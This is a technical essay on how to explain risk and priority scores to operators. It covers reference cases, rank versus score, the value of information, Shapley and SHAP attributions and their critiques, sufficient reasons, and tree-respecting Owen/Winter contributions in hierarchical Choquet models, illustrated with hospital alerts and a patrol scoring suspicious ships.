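After an alert, the natural comparison is with what the operator saw last. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) uses this comparison for hospital patients, who may have hundreds of new test results and other events between a doctor's visits. The method takes the record as it stood at the last visit and fills in each later measurement with the most recent earlier value. It then works out which of the new results account for the change in predicted risk.

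For example, a patient's temperature may have risen from 98°F to 102°F since the doctor's last visit. A small change from 102°F might hardly affect the predicted risk, so a method that tests only small changes around the current reading could miss the fever's effect. Comparing 102°F with 98°F includes the effect of crossing the fever threshold of 100.4°F.

Hardt and colleagues also consider a simpler method, which assigns each change in risk to the event that arrived at that moment. The assigned amounts always add up to the total rise, but each event's share can depend on the order of events. Suppose a patrol is tracking a ship that speeds towards the shore at 10:00, and the radar reveals an identity mismatch at 10:05. The score stays at 0 until 10:05 and then jumps to 2/3, so the method assigns the whole rise to the mismatch. If the mismatch came first, the method would assign 1/3 to each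 event, even though the ship would end up in the same state.

It is usually better to compare a score with its value when the operator last looked than with its value a fixed interval ago, but this can hide a slow change. A commander who checks a ship every minute might see only small rises in its score all morning, so the system should also keep the state at the start of the watch. For longer records, *DynSurvX* (2026) calculates the contribution of a measurement's whole history, then divides that history into intervals to find when the measurement mattered.

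An explanation of why a score rose still describes the model and may not describe the patient. Hardt and colleagues found that a lung volume of 500 ml was associated with high risk, although it is a normal value. Doctors more often set a ventilator to a target volume, commonly 500 ml, when a patient is seriously ill. A doctor who tried to "correct" the volume would be acting on a sign of serious illness rather than its cause.

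### Explaining a score and explaining a rank

All the comparisons in the patrol examples so far explain a score, but operators may act on a rank. A commander with one free boat needs to know which ship ranks first. In a hospital that uses the early warning score, a patient with a total of 7 should get an emergency assessment no matter how many other patients score higher. It is therefore better to explain the rank when operators allocate a limited resource, and the score when they act at a fixed threshold.

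The explanations can differ because raising a score doesn't always raise the rank. In the college example, an applicant named Dia ranks third with a score of 4.4. A better essay would raise her score to 4.6, but she would only tie with the two applicants above her and still be listed third.

Pliatsika and colleagues adapt the Shapley value to ranks. They replace some of an item's values with those of other items, find the altered item's new rank, and average the change in rank over many replacements. Texas A&M University, for example, ranks 34th of the 189 departments. Interdisciplinary research contributes most to its score, and theory research lowers it. Systems research, however, contributes most to its rank, at about 21 places, and theory adds about 2.

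The calculation is fast enough for a small patrol. In tests on 86 tennis players with six features each, it took 0.026 seconds per player. For 3,546 people with ten features each, the exact version took more than half an hour per person, but an approximation that reused stored results took about 9 seconds.

Pliatsika and colleagues also tested whether the rank explanations help people. Seven participants saw explanations of rank and six saw explanations of score. The rank group answered 73% of 22 questions correctly, compared with 67% for the score group, and was slightly more confident. The difference is just over one question, the groups were very small, and the participants were academics who weren't making operational decisions. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

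A method that keeps the other items fixed can't explain a rank that changed because other items moved. For example, a ship in a patrol's ranking can go from third to first without changing if the patrol stops the two ships above it. The commander then needs to hear about those two ships, and an explanation based on the third ship's speed would be wrong.

When the scores of the ship and other ships have all changed, the designer can separate the effects by putting the ship's new score into the old list. Suppose the ship has moved from fifth to second, but its new score would have put it fourth in the old list. Its own change then accounts for one place and the other ships' changes account for two. Putting the old score into the new list may give a different split, because the effects overlap, as they do for the mismatch and the capability to escape.

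*RankSHAP* (2024) explains an entire ranked list. This might help someone auditing the system, but a commander deciding about one ship needs an explanation for that ship.

### What to check next

A score can be low only because some criteria haven't been checked. Labreuche and Fossier describe a ship with an identity mismatch whose smuggling status and speed are unknown. The system sets the unknown values to low, which gives a score of 1/3. The commander can't investigate everything, so they compare the ship with the most threatening possible case to see which unknown criteria contribute most to the difference in score. Labreuche and Fossier recommend checking the speed before looking for evidence of smuggling.

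Changing inputs one at a time supports this advice. A smuggling finding alone does not change the score, because the mismatch has already made the ship suspicious. If one speed reading is high, kinematics rises to 0.5 and capability to escape rises to 0.4, which raises the score by 0.133, to 0.467. If both are high, the score rises by 0.267, to 0.6.

Their comparison has a small flaw, though. Their most threatening case also moves the ship close to shore, even though its position is known. The reference should be the worst case still possible given the known facts. For a ship that is definitely far from shore, the highest possible score is 0.867, not 1. Speed still comes first in this example, but the mistake could change the order in another model.

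A more serious limitation is that a check may not be worthwhile even if it could change the score a lot. Decision theorists measure the value of information as how much they expect a finding to improve the decision, minus the time, effort and money needed to get it. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, apply this idea to displays for NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. They give information no value if it wouldn't change the engineer's action, and they subtract the harm caused by the delay in reading it. When information takes effort to get, calculating its value also requires an estimate of how likely each result is.

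Suppose the commander sends a boat when a score reaches 0.5. In Labreuche and Fossier's example, one high speed reading would raise the score to 0.467, so it wouldn't change the decision alone, but two high readings would.

Sometimes the value of information reverses the order of the checks. Take a ship with an identity mismatch that is close to shore, with a score of 0.6. Its speed and smuggling status are unknown. A smuggling finding would raise the score to 0.867, while two high speed readings would raise it only to 0.667, so the worst-case comparison favours the smuggling check. Now suppose, with invented figures, that the commander sends a boat at 0.65:

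| Check | Time needed | Chance of a high result | Score after a high result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the police about smuggling | 10 minutes | 2% | 0.867 |
| Read the speeds from the radar record | 10 seconds | 30% | 0.667 |

Either result would lead the commander to send a boat, but the speed check is 15 times as likely to produce one and takes a sixtieth of the time. Even ignoring the delay, the smuggling check is better only if catching a suspected smuggler is worth more than 15 times as much as catching a fast ship.

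The value of information also has a weakness when people assess checks one at a time, a shortcut that Horvitz and Barry suggest for practical systems. Suppose the commander sends a boat to the ship far from shore only if the score is at least 0.8. High speed alone would raise the score to 0.6 and a smuggling finding alone would leave it at 1/3, so each check appears worthless. Together they would raise it to 0.867 and change the decision. A contribution method would give both some credit, because it considers changes in combination.

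A designer can therefore use contributions to shortlist checks, including pairs of checks, and then remove those that take too long or are unlikely to change the action. A full calculation needs probabilities and a value for every outcome, and Horvitz and Barry were concerned about how much modelling this can require. A patrol could start with its own records of how long each check takes and how often it finds anything.

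## Finding each factor's contribution in a flat score

After choosing a reference, the designer has to divide the difference between the two scores among the criteria. In a weighted sum, this takes one multiplication per criterion. When criteria interact, it is harder, and two methods can divide the same difference very differently.

### Weighted sums

In a weighted sum, a criterion's contribution is its weight times the difference between its two values:

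```
contribution = weight × (value for the item − value for the reference)
```

Klein (1987), in *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, gives an example from a computer room. The queue of files waiting to print is nearly full, and the system will crash if it fills up. The operator can send one huge file back to its owner's disk or print it on a fast printer that uses expensive paper. Klein's model scores each plan on five criteria, where 1 is the best value. The plans tie on two criteria, so the other three explain why sending the file back scores 0.85 and printing it scores 0.80:

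| Criterion | Weight | Send back | Print | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for the file's owner | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.15 |
| Cost of materials | 0.20 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.12 |
| Time to clear the queue | 0.20 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.08 |
| Total | | | | +0.05 |

The contributions add up to the gap, and each one stays the same whatever values the other criteria take.

A list of weights would not explain this choice. One of the tied criteria, whether the owner gets the output in the form requested, also has a weight of 0.25, but it contributes nothing because both plans do equally well on it. Even as a general guide to importance, weights are reliable only if all the criteria use the same calibrated scale and no veto or threshold affects the decision, according to *On importance indices in multicriteria decision making* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Ridaoui, 2019). The early warning score for patients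 breaks the second condition, since one extreme reading calls for an urgent review whatever the total.

### Compellingness and the missing sign

Compellingness is an older measure of contribution. Labreuche and Fossier define it as the weight times the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The system then shows the operator the few criteria with the largest values.

In Klein's example, the most compelling criterion is the owner's delay, at 0.15. An operator who reads that the system chose to send the file back "mainly because of the delay" will think this plan is quicker for the owner, when it is slower. The sizes also add up to 0.35, seven times the real gap, so the operator can't tell that this was a close decision.

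The original version, in Carenini and Moore's *A Strategy for Generating Evaluative Arguments*, includes the sign in Klein's formula. They ignore the sign only when choosing which factors to mention, then sort those factors into arguments for and against. They do the same when describing a single house to a buyer. A location she loves (0.9) and one she hates (0.1) are equally worth mentioning, but the text has to make clear whether the location counts for or against the house.

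The sign of a contribution can also cause problems when the question is what matters in general. Very slow and very fast breathing both earn 3 points in the early warning score, so going from one extreme to the other changes the score by 0, even though breathing matters. Grabisch and colleagues suggest calculating both a signed average, which shows the overall direction, and an absolute average, which shows how much the criterion moves the score either way. An explanation of one patient's score doesn't have this problem and should keep the sign.

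### When the criteria interact

A weighted sum assumes that the decision maker's preferences on some criteria don't depend on the values of the others. Real preferences rarely meet this condition, according to *Interpretation of multicriteria decision making models with interacting criteria* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2019).

Labreuche and Fossier show the consequences with a score that has only two criteria:

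```
score = ( u1 + min(u1, u2) ) / 2
```

In this abstract example, u1 could be how suspicious a ship is and u2 how hard it is to catch. Half of the score then depends on suspicion alone, and the other half requires both. If a ship stays hard to catch (0.9) while its suspicion rises from 0.3 to 1, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.95. Since only suspicion changed, it should get credit for the whole rise of 0.65.

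One extension of compellingness to interacting criteria gives a different answer. It uses the fact that the formula acts like a weighted sum as long as the order of the two values stays the same. If u1 is smaller, the minimum is u1 and the score is simply u1, so the local weights are 1 and 0. If u2 is smaller, the score is half of each, so both weights are 1/2. The method multiplies each value by its local weight before and after the change, then subtracts:

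| | Local weights | Suspicion | Hard to catch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (0.3, 0.9) | 1 and 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| After (1, 0.9) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Change | | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

More than two thirds of the credit goes to a criterion that did not change. The parts still add up to the correct total, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The answer is also unstable. If suspicion rises only to 0.89, just below the 0.9 threshold, the weights remain 1 and 0, and the whole contribution (0.59) is assigned to suspicion. If it rises to 0.91, the weights switch, and the split becomes 0.155 for suspicion and 0.45 for being hard to catch. The two final scores differ by only 0.015, which could easily be measurement error. A commander watching the explanation would see the main reason switch back and forth even though the ship's behavior hadn't changed.

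### The Shapley value

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members, which can also be applied to a score. The method starts from the reference and changes the criteria one at a time to the item's values, recording how much the score moves at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the criteria. A criterion's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders.

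In the example above, the order makes no difference. Changing suspicion always adds 0.65, and the other criterion adds nothing because it stays at 0.9, so the values are 0.65 and 0.

The averaging matters when both criteria change. Suppose the ship starts at (0.3, 0.4), which also scores 0.30, and again ends at (1, 0.9):

| Order | Suspicion | Hard to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
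| Hard to catch first | 0.65 | 0 |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.125 |

Being harder to catch adds nothing to a ship's score when the ship is barely suspicious, but adds 0.25 when it is very suspicious. The Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 0.125.

The general formula for criterion i among n criteria is:

```
φ(i) = sum over S of  |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
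```

S stands for each set of criteria that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of criteria in it. v(S) is how much the score changes when only the criteria in S move from their reference values to the item's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the criteria in which exactly those in S come before i.

Four properties together single out this formula, and no other rule has all of them:

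- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole difference.
- Null player: a criterion that never changes the score gets 0.
- Symmetry: numbering the criteria differently doesn't change their contributions, so two criteria with the same effects get equal shares.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two parts, a criterion's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the parts.

The local-weight method fails the null player test in the ship example. Labreuche and Fossier add that additivity guarantees that small changes in the model can't make the contributions jump. For a weighted sum, each factor's Shapley value is its weight times the signed difference, so a designer can use one method for both kinds of score.

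Efficiency is the most disputed of the four. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2017), in *Axiomatization of an importance index for k-ary games*, argue that efficiency makes sense for dividing money but is not justified as a rule for measuring the general importance of criteria, especially if the score can fall as a criterion rises. Their objection is convincing for general importance, but it is weaker when an operator has just watched a score rise from 0.30 to 0.95 and wants to know how much each factor contributed to the 0.65 increase.

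An exact answer needs the score for every combination of old and new values, and the number of combinations grows quickly, from 64 for six criteria to about a million for 20. But for flat Choquet integrals in which only pairs interact, Labreuche and Fossier show that it is enough to take each pair separately and average over two cases, with the other criterion at its old value and at its new value.

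### SHAP and learned risk models

Many risk scores come from models fitted to data on past cases, such as hospital records. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value to these models.

A learned model usually needs a value for every input, so SHAP can't just leave out a patient's pulse to see what difference it makes. In its common form, it substitutes values from a set of other cases, called the background data. To find v(S), it keeps the patient's own values for the inputs in S, fills in the rest from each background case, and averages the model's predictions. It then subtracts the average prediction for the background cases. The contributions add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and that average. This is equivalent to comparing the patient with each background case separately and averaging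 the results.

The background is SHAP's version of the typical case, so it affects the explanation in the same way. Here is the two-criterion ship score again, for a ship at (1, 0.9) with a score of 0.95:

| Background ships | Their average score | Suspicion | Hard to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely suspicious, hard to catch (0.3, 0.9) | 0.30 | +0.65 | 0 |
| Very suspicious, easy to catch (1, 0.3) | 0.65 | 0 | +0.30 |
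| Half of each | 0.475 | +0.325 | +0.15 |

Developers often take the background from the data they used to train the model. If that data comes mostly from ships a patrol had already stopped, suspicion will look unimportant, because nearly every ship in the background was suspicious.

When a model predicts a probability, SHAP software often reports each factor's contribution as a change in the logarithm of the odds, because the model adds up its terms on that scale. A contribution of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises a risk of 2% to about 4% and a risk of 50% to about 67%. An operator therefore shouldn't read 0.7 as 70 percentage points.

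### Objections to Shapley-based explanations

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theory problem Shapley solved doesn't match what people want from an explanation. It advises against using Shapley values this way except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. Comparing two known ships under a known formula is arguably such a setting, since each number is an average change in score between two states that the commander can look up. Using Shapley values is much harder to defend for a learned model with a background that nobody has examined.

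Every "why" question needs a comparison, which weakens the objection that a factor's contribution depends on the background. The problem is leaving the background unstated, which a designer can fix by telling the operator what it contains.

Impossible combinations are a more serious problem. Half the orders for changing a slow ship into a fast one raise its current speed before its maximum speed, which produces a ship with a current speed above its maximum. The patrol model still gives this combination a sensible value because its formula averages the two speeds. Labreuche and Fossier explicitly allow combinations that match no real ship.

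A learned model may do something strange in these cases, because its training data contain none. Suppose the two speeds were either both low or both high for every ship in the data. Then these three formulas fit the data equally well, but they give a fast ship very different explanations when the reference is a slow one:

| Learned formula | Current speed | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Current speed | +1 | 0 |
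| Maximum speed | 0 | +1 |
| 3 × current speed − 2 × maximum speed | +3 | −2 |

One reply is to fill in the missing inputs only with values that are plausible given the known ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland published methods for this in 2021. Each speed would then get half the credit under all three formulas, because knowing one speed reveals the other. But this can give credit to an input the model doesn't use, which misleads someone looking for a fault in the model.

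Treating the two speeds as a single factor is usually simpler for an operator. That factor contributes +1 under all three formulas, and the calculation never includes the impossible ship.

A third objection rests on a logical definition of relevance used in several papers from 2023, which call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one smallest set of facts that guarantees the model's answer. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that Shapley values can give a relevant input no credit while giving some to an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no models with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can get more credit than a relevant one.

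An irrelevant input can have a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose an alarm sounds if a ship has an identity mismatch or a smuggling suspicion, and the background data contains all four combinations equally often. The alarm sounds for 3/4 of the background data. For a ship with a mismatch and no smuggling suspicion, the mismatch alone guarantees the alarm, so the smuggling status is irrelevant. Yet the smuggling status has a Shapley value of −1/8, and the mismatch has a value of +3/8.

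One can reasonably defend the −1/8, because the absence of a smuggling suspicion does make an alarm less likely when nobody knows whether there is a mismatch. But this doesn't help a commander who already knows about the mismatch and wants to know why the alarm is sounding.

With a background that covers every combination, a relevant input can get a Shapley value of 0 only if it raises the score in some cases and lowers it in others, so that its effects cancel out. This can't happen in the patrol model, where a high value never lowers the score. It can happen in learned medical models, where both very low and very high readings may be dangerous. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces part of the problem to sets of inputs that the calculation should exclude, and concludes that any tool built on Shapley values is "fundamentally flawed", which is too broad a conclusion for scores like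 the patrol's.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common the problem functions are. The papers' prediction that Shapley values will mislead decision makers still needs testing with real operators, because their proofs are only about functions.

### Facts that settle the decision

*Necessary and Sufficient Explanations of Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models* (Labreuche and Bresson, 2023) describes two kinds of reason that the logical approach also offers as an alternative to shares. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that keeps the decision the same however the other facts change. A necessary reason, also called a counterfactual explanation, identifies what would have to change for the decision to be different.

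Take the earlier patrol ship that scores 2/3, with its identity mismatch, two high speeds and position near the shore. Suppose the commander sends a boat at 0.5. There are two sufficient reasons:

- The mismatch and the position near the shore, which guarantee a score of at least 0.6.
- The mismatch and both high speeds, which also guarantee at least 0.6.

The mismatch is the only fact whose removal would cancel the boat by itself, because the score would then be 0. The score would also fall below 0.5, to 0.467, if the ship turned out to be far from shore and had slowed down.

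Shapley shares don't show the commander how the score would change if a fact were wrong. Starting from a score of 0, the Shapley value gives 1/2 to the mismatch and 1/6 to the capability to escape, so a commander who learns that a faulty transmitter caused the mismatch might subtract 1/2 and expect 1/6 to remain. That subtraction is unreliable because each share is an average over many orders of adding the factors. The message "No boat needed if the identity mismatch is an error" is just as short and identifies the fact to check.

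Reasons therefore suit operators who act at a fixed threshold and may doubt one of the facts. They also save checking time, because once the commander has confirmed the mismatch and the position, the ship's speed cannot change the decision.

Sufficient reasons work less well when there is no threshold, for example when an operator only wants to know why a score has risen. They also get long when many small factors add up. Suppose a score counts ten equally important warning signs and triggers an action at six. An item with seven signs has seven sufficient reasons, each listing six of the signs. A list of the largest contributions at least ranks the factors when their weights differ.

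Reasons can also change abruptly with the threshold. If the commander raised it from 0.5 to 0.65, the same ship would still qualify, but the only sufficient reason would be all four facts together. The shares don't depend on the threshold.

Impossible combinations can also add unnecessary facts to a reason. The reason with both speeds doesn't need the maximum speed, because a ship that is fast now must have a high maximum speed. Among real ships, the mismatch and the current speed are enough. Labreuche and Bresson propose a weaker kind of sufficient reason for cases where letting the other criteria change in every possible way is too strict. They also let a reason include the weights that have to stay the same, so an explanation could mention that the commander considers a criterion especially important. They use mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to calculate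 reasons for hierarchical Choquet models.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to choose between shares and reasons. They value an explanation by how much it could improve a specified decision, and they distinguish the best result anyone could achieve with it, the part of that benefit people don't already get without it, and its actual effect on what people do. A reason that names the mismatch may add little for the commander if the mismatch is already flashing on the radar screen. A warning that the whole score depends on the mismatch could add much more, because the radar doesn't show that.

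## Finding each factor's contribution in a hierarchical score

In a hierarchical score, the plain Shapley value can produce different explanations of the same ship's score for two readers. Labreuche and Fossier describe how this could happen on patrol. The commander works with all six criteria, but a provincial governor, who may have to approve the decision about a suspicious ship, wants less detail. The governor therefore sees a smaller tree, in which "capability to escape interception" is a single factor that isn't broken down further, but the explanation still needs to agree with the commander's.

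### When the tree changes the contributions

If every node is a weighted sum, the tree doesn't affect the contributions, just as it doesn't affect the scores. A criterion's contribution is then the difference between its two values, multiplied by all the weights on its path to the top.

The tree also makes no difference if the score is a sum of terms that involve at most two criteria each. For a term like min(u1, u2), the credit depends only on which of the two criteria changes first, and each comes first in half of all orders. Each also comes first half the time if the calculation uses only the orders that keep each branch of a tree together, because reversing such an order swaps which criterion comes first and still keeps the branches together.

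Some models that their designers call hierarchical combine all the lowest-level criteria in one step and use the tree only to group them under headings. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2020), in *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured*, use such a model to sort 28 European countries into credit rating classes. It combines the criteria with a single Choquet integral that includes interactions only between pairs. To score a country on one group of criteria, they set every criterion outside the group to zero, calculate the overall score and divide it by the group's weight. For a model like this, a designer can calculate the plain Shapley value of each criterion and add up the values in each group.

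In the patrol model, though, the capability to escape combines three criteria before it interacts with the mismatch at the top node. Three or more criteria can therefore interact at once, which makes the contributions depend on the structure of the tree.

### One ship, two explanations

Take the ship whose score rises from 0 to 2/3 when it acquires an identity mismatch, speeds up and comes close to shore. In the governor's tree, only two factors change, so there are two orders to average:

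| Order | Identity mismatch | Capability to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch first | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Capability first | 2/3 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/6 |

In the commander's full tree, four criteria change: the mismatch, the two speeds and the position. The mismatch adds 1/3 to the score, plus a third of whatever capability to escape (v9) the ship already has when the mismatch appears. In the plain Shapley calculation, the mismatch is equally likely to come first, second, third or last:

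| Escape criteria already changed | Average v9 | Effect of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.511 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.622 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.533 |

The mismatch now gets 8/15 (0.533), and the three escape criteria share 2/15, with 1/15 for the position and 1/30 for each of the two speeds. The governor reads that the mismatch mattered three times as much as the capability to escape, while the commander reads four times as much.

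Opening a node to show more detail has raised the share of a factor outside that node, even though the ship and its score are unchanged. The gap appears because being near the shore is enough by itself to bring v9 to 0.8. When the three escape criteria change separately, the ship is usually already hard to intercept before all three have changed, so the mismatch tends to occur when it has a large effect.

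### Building a tree-respecting contribution

Labreuche and Fossier fix this by restricting the orders. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the allowed orders, which are those that keep all the criteria under each node next to each other.
2. For each allowed order, record the effect of each criterion as it changes, just as for the plain Shapley value.
3. Average each criterion's effect over the allowed orders.
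4. Add up the criteria under each node to get the node's contribution.

With the criteria numbered as in the patrol model, the order 5, 4, 6, 2, 3, 1 is allowed. The order 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6 isn't, because the mismatch (1) splits up the three escape criteria (4, 5 and 6). The number of allowed orders is the product of the number of ways to arrange each node's children. The top node's three children can be arranged in 6 ways, and the two children of each of the other three nodes in 2 ways, so 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 of the 720 possible orders are allowed.

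In every allowed order, the escape criteria all change either before the mismatch or after it. The ship's v9 is therefore 1 or 0 when the mismatch appears, so the mismatch adds 2/3 or 1/3, and its average contribution is 1/2. The commander now gets the same answer as the governor.

The remaining 1/6 belongs to the capability to escape, and the same method divides it among the escape criteria. These criteria have an effect only when they change after the mismatch, which happens in half of the orders. In those orders, position adds 0.8/3 if it changes before the speeds and 0.2/3 if it changes after them. Averaged over all orders, position contributes 1/12, which leaves 1/12 for kinematics, or 1/24 for each speed.

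Labreuche and Fossier publish two other results alongside these. One is for a ship that changes in the same way but was suspected of both kinds of smuggling from the start. The other compares the lowest possible case with the highest to show what matters in general.

| Factor | Unsuspected ship | Suspected ship | In general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity mismatch | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Suspicion of illegal activity | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
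| – Drug smuggling | 0 | 0 | 2/15 |
| – Human smuggling | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Capability to escape | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| – Proximity to shore | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| – Kinematics | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| – – Current speed | 1/24 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| – – Maximum speed | 1/24 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Change in score | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The main reason differs between the two ships, as changing one factor at a time suggested earlier, and the general column predicts neither result.

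The general column is easy to check by hand. When each node is a Choquet integral in which only pairs interact, a criterion's general importance is the product of the importances along its path. For example, human smuggling has its own weight of 0.2 in node 7 and gets half of the 0.8 weight it shares with drug smuggling, so its importance there is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Node 7 has an importance of 1/3 at the top, so human smuggling's general importance is 0.6 × 1/3 = 1/5.

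### Six properties and one method

The restriction on orders may look like an arbitrary patch. Labreuche and Fossier justify it by starting from six properties that an explanation should have:

| Property | What it requires | What it gives the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted values | The calculation uses only the two items' own values, in any mixture | The reasons never depend on a speed that neither ship had |
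| Null attribute | A criterion that never changes the score gets 0 | New drug suspicion gets no credit if the ship was already under suspicion of human smuggling |
| Restricted equal treatment | Two criteria under the same node get equal shares if they have the same effects | Current and maximum speed get equal credit when both go from low to high |
| Additivity | If the score is a sum of two parts, so are the contributions | A small change in the model can't make the reasons jump |
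| Generalised efficiency | The top node gets the whole difference, and each node's contribution equals the sum of its children's | The commander can open any node and find the same total inside |
| Consistency with a restricted tree | Closing a branch leaves the contributions outside it unchanged | The commander and the governor see the same number for the mismatch |

They then state a theorem that only one method, the average over allowed orders, has all six properties. They omit the proof for lack of space.

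The theorem is useful because it shows designers what they would lose by choosing a different method. The plain Shapley value, with nodes added up from their criteria, has the first five properties but not the sixth, as the 8/15 shows. However, it treats any two criteria with the same effects equally, wherever they are in the tree, while the third property guarantees this for the tree-respecting contribution only when the criteria are under the same node. The main objection to the tree-respecting contribution is based on this weaker guarantee.

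### Comparing two ships on the list

The same calculation explains why one ship ranks above another. Suppose the commander has one free boat. Ship A is the one with the mismatch, high speeds and a position near the shore, and it scores 2/3. Ship B is slow and far out, with no mismatch, but the patrol suspects it of human smuggling, so it scores 1/3. With ship B as the reference, the three top-level factors can change in six orders:

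| Order | Identity mismatch | Smuggling suspicion | Capability to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, suspicion, capability | 0 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Mismatch, capability, suspicion | 0 | −1/3 | +2/3 |
| Suspicion, mismatch, capability | +1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| Suspicion, capability, mismatch | +2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Capability, mismatch, suspicion | +1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| Capability, suspicion, mismatch | +2/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 |
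| Average | +1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 |

Ship A scores 1/3 higher than ship B because its mismatch and its capability to escape each add 1/3 to the difference, while the suspicion attached to ship B subtracts 1/3. The commander can expand the capability to escape to see that position contributes 1/6 and each speed contributes 1/12.

For this pair, the choice of method can also change which reason comes first. A plain Shapley calculation over the separate criteria gives the mismatch 0.367 and the capability to escape 0.333. The commander would read that the mismatch is the main reason, while the governor, with the smaller tree, would see a tie. A system that displays only the largest factor would give them different explanations of the same ranking.

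### The Owen value and the Winter value

The game theorist Guillermo Owen restricted the orders in 1977, before the idea was used in explanations. He adapted the Shapley value to players who have already formed groups, such as political parties in an alliance, by counting only the orders in which the members of each group arrive together. Labreuche and Fossier call their version an extended Owen value because Owen's allows only one level of groups.

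They presented the extension to trees as new in 2018, but Eyal Winter had already defined it for nested groups in 1989. Fulop's master's thesis, *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), sets out the two definitions side by side. Winter illustrated his with trade, where municipalities belong to regions, regions to countries, and countries to free trade areas. He also proved that a group's total doesn't depend on how its members divide into smaller groups, which is why the governor can close a node safely. The later paper *Explanation with the Winter value* uses the older name.

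The SHAP software library includes PartitionExplainer, a tool that works with a hierarchy of inputs and is the default for text and images. The library's documentation calls the tool's results Owen values, but Fulop shows that they are a special case of Winter values, for trees that always join two groups at a time.

PartitionExplainer normally builds its tree by clustering related inputs, which can produce a tree the commander wouldn't recognise. If smugglers in the area usually speed up near land, clustering might group current speed with proximity to shore and separate it from maximum speed. The contributions would still add up, but none would be for kinematics as a whole. If the model already has a tree, the designer should supply it. Fulop wrote an exact method for this, which was being merged into the library in 2024.

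### How long the calculation takes

Restricting the orders also reduces computation. To find the contribution of the drug suspicion, the system only has to open the nodes above it, and it can treat the mismatch and the capability to escape as single inputs. That leaves four inputs (mismatch, drug smuggling, human smuggling and capability to escape), so the system needs the scores of 16 combinations instead of 64. The consistency property guarantees that this simplification doesn't change the drug suspicion's contribution.

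In general, the number of scores needed for one contribution is:

```
2 × product, over the nodes above it, of 2^(number of children − 1)
```

The nodes above the current speed have three, two and two children, so finding its contribution requires 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 scores. The advantage over a plain Shapley value, which is calculated over every combination, grows quickly with the size of the tree. With 27 criteria in three levels of three, one contribution requires 128 scores, compared with about 134 million for the plain Shapley value.

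Labreuche and Fossier timed the method on 25,000 randomly generated trees of Choquet integrals, on an ordinary processor of the time:

| Criteria | Median seconds per contribution | Exceeded by 5% of trees |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 31–40 | 0.035 | 0.73 |
| 61–70 | 0.32 | 5.5 |
| 91–100 | 1.2 | 16 |

The method is reportedly fast enough for interactive use with up to 40 criteria, which covers most real models. On a real model with 29 criteria, computing one contribution took 0.05 seconds with the shortcut and 0.8 seconds without it.

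These times are for one contribution, and the full list takes longer. For 40 criteria, the median time for the whole list is about 1.4 seconds, but the slowest 5% of trees would need 29 seconds or more, too long for a commander who has eight seconds for the explanation. The slow trees are lopsided, so closing their side branches removes very little. Labreuche and Fossier think such trees are very unlikely in practice. If one occurs, the designer can cut it at a certain depth. The operator then sees less detail, but the contributions of the remaining nodes stay exactly the same.

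The later paper speeds up the calculation for hierarchical Choquet integrals without approximating. Before working through all the combinations, its algorithm finds the lowest and highest values each branch can take and drops any branch that can't affect the result. For the ship already under suspicion of smuggling, v7 is 1 in every combination, so max(v1, v7) is always 1 and the algorithm can ignore that term. At best, this removes most of the tree at the top level and leaves only a few operations, but if no branch can be dropped, the time spent finding the bounds is wasted. The paper reports large average reductions in computation in simulations where inputs interact only in pairs within each node.

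The paper also covers nodes with hundreds of inputs, which have too many combinations to count. A Choquet integral is a weighted sum of minimums, and the paper shows that the time needed for each minimum grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

Models that multiply values instead of taking minimums are easier still to explain. *Explaining Hierarchical Multi-linear Models* (Labreuche, 2019) shows that the computation needed grows in proportion to the depth of the tree, because the score changes linearly with each node and the calculation can handle one level at a time. The paper also covers imprecise inputs. If the radar gives a ship's distance from shore only as a range, the contributions become ranges too, which avoids the false precision of a single figure when the range is wide.

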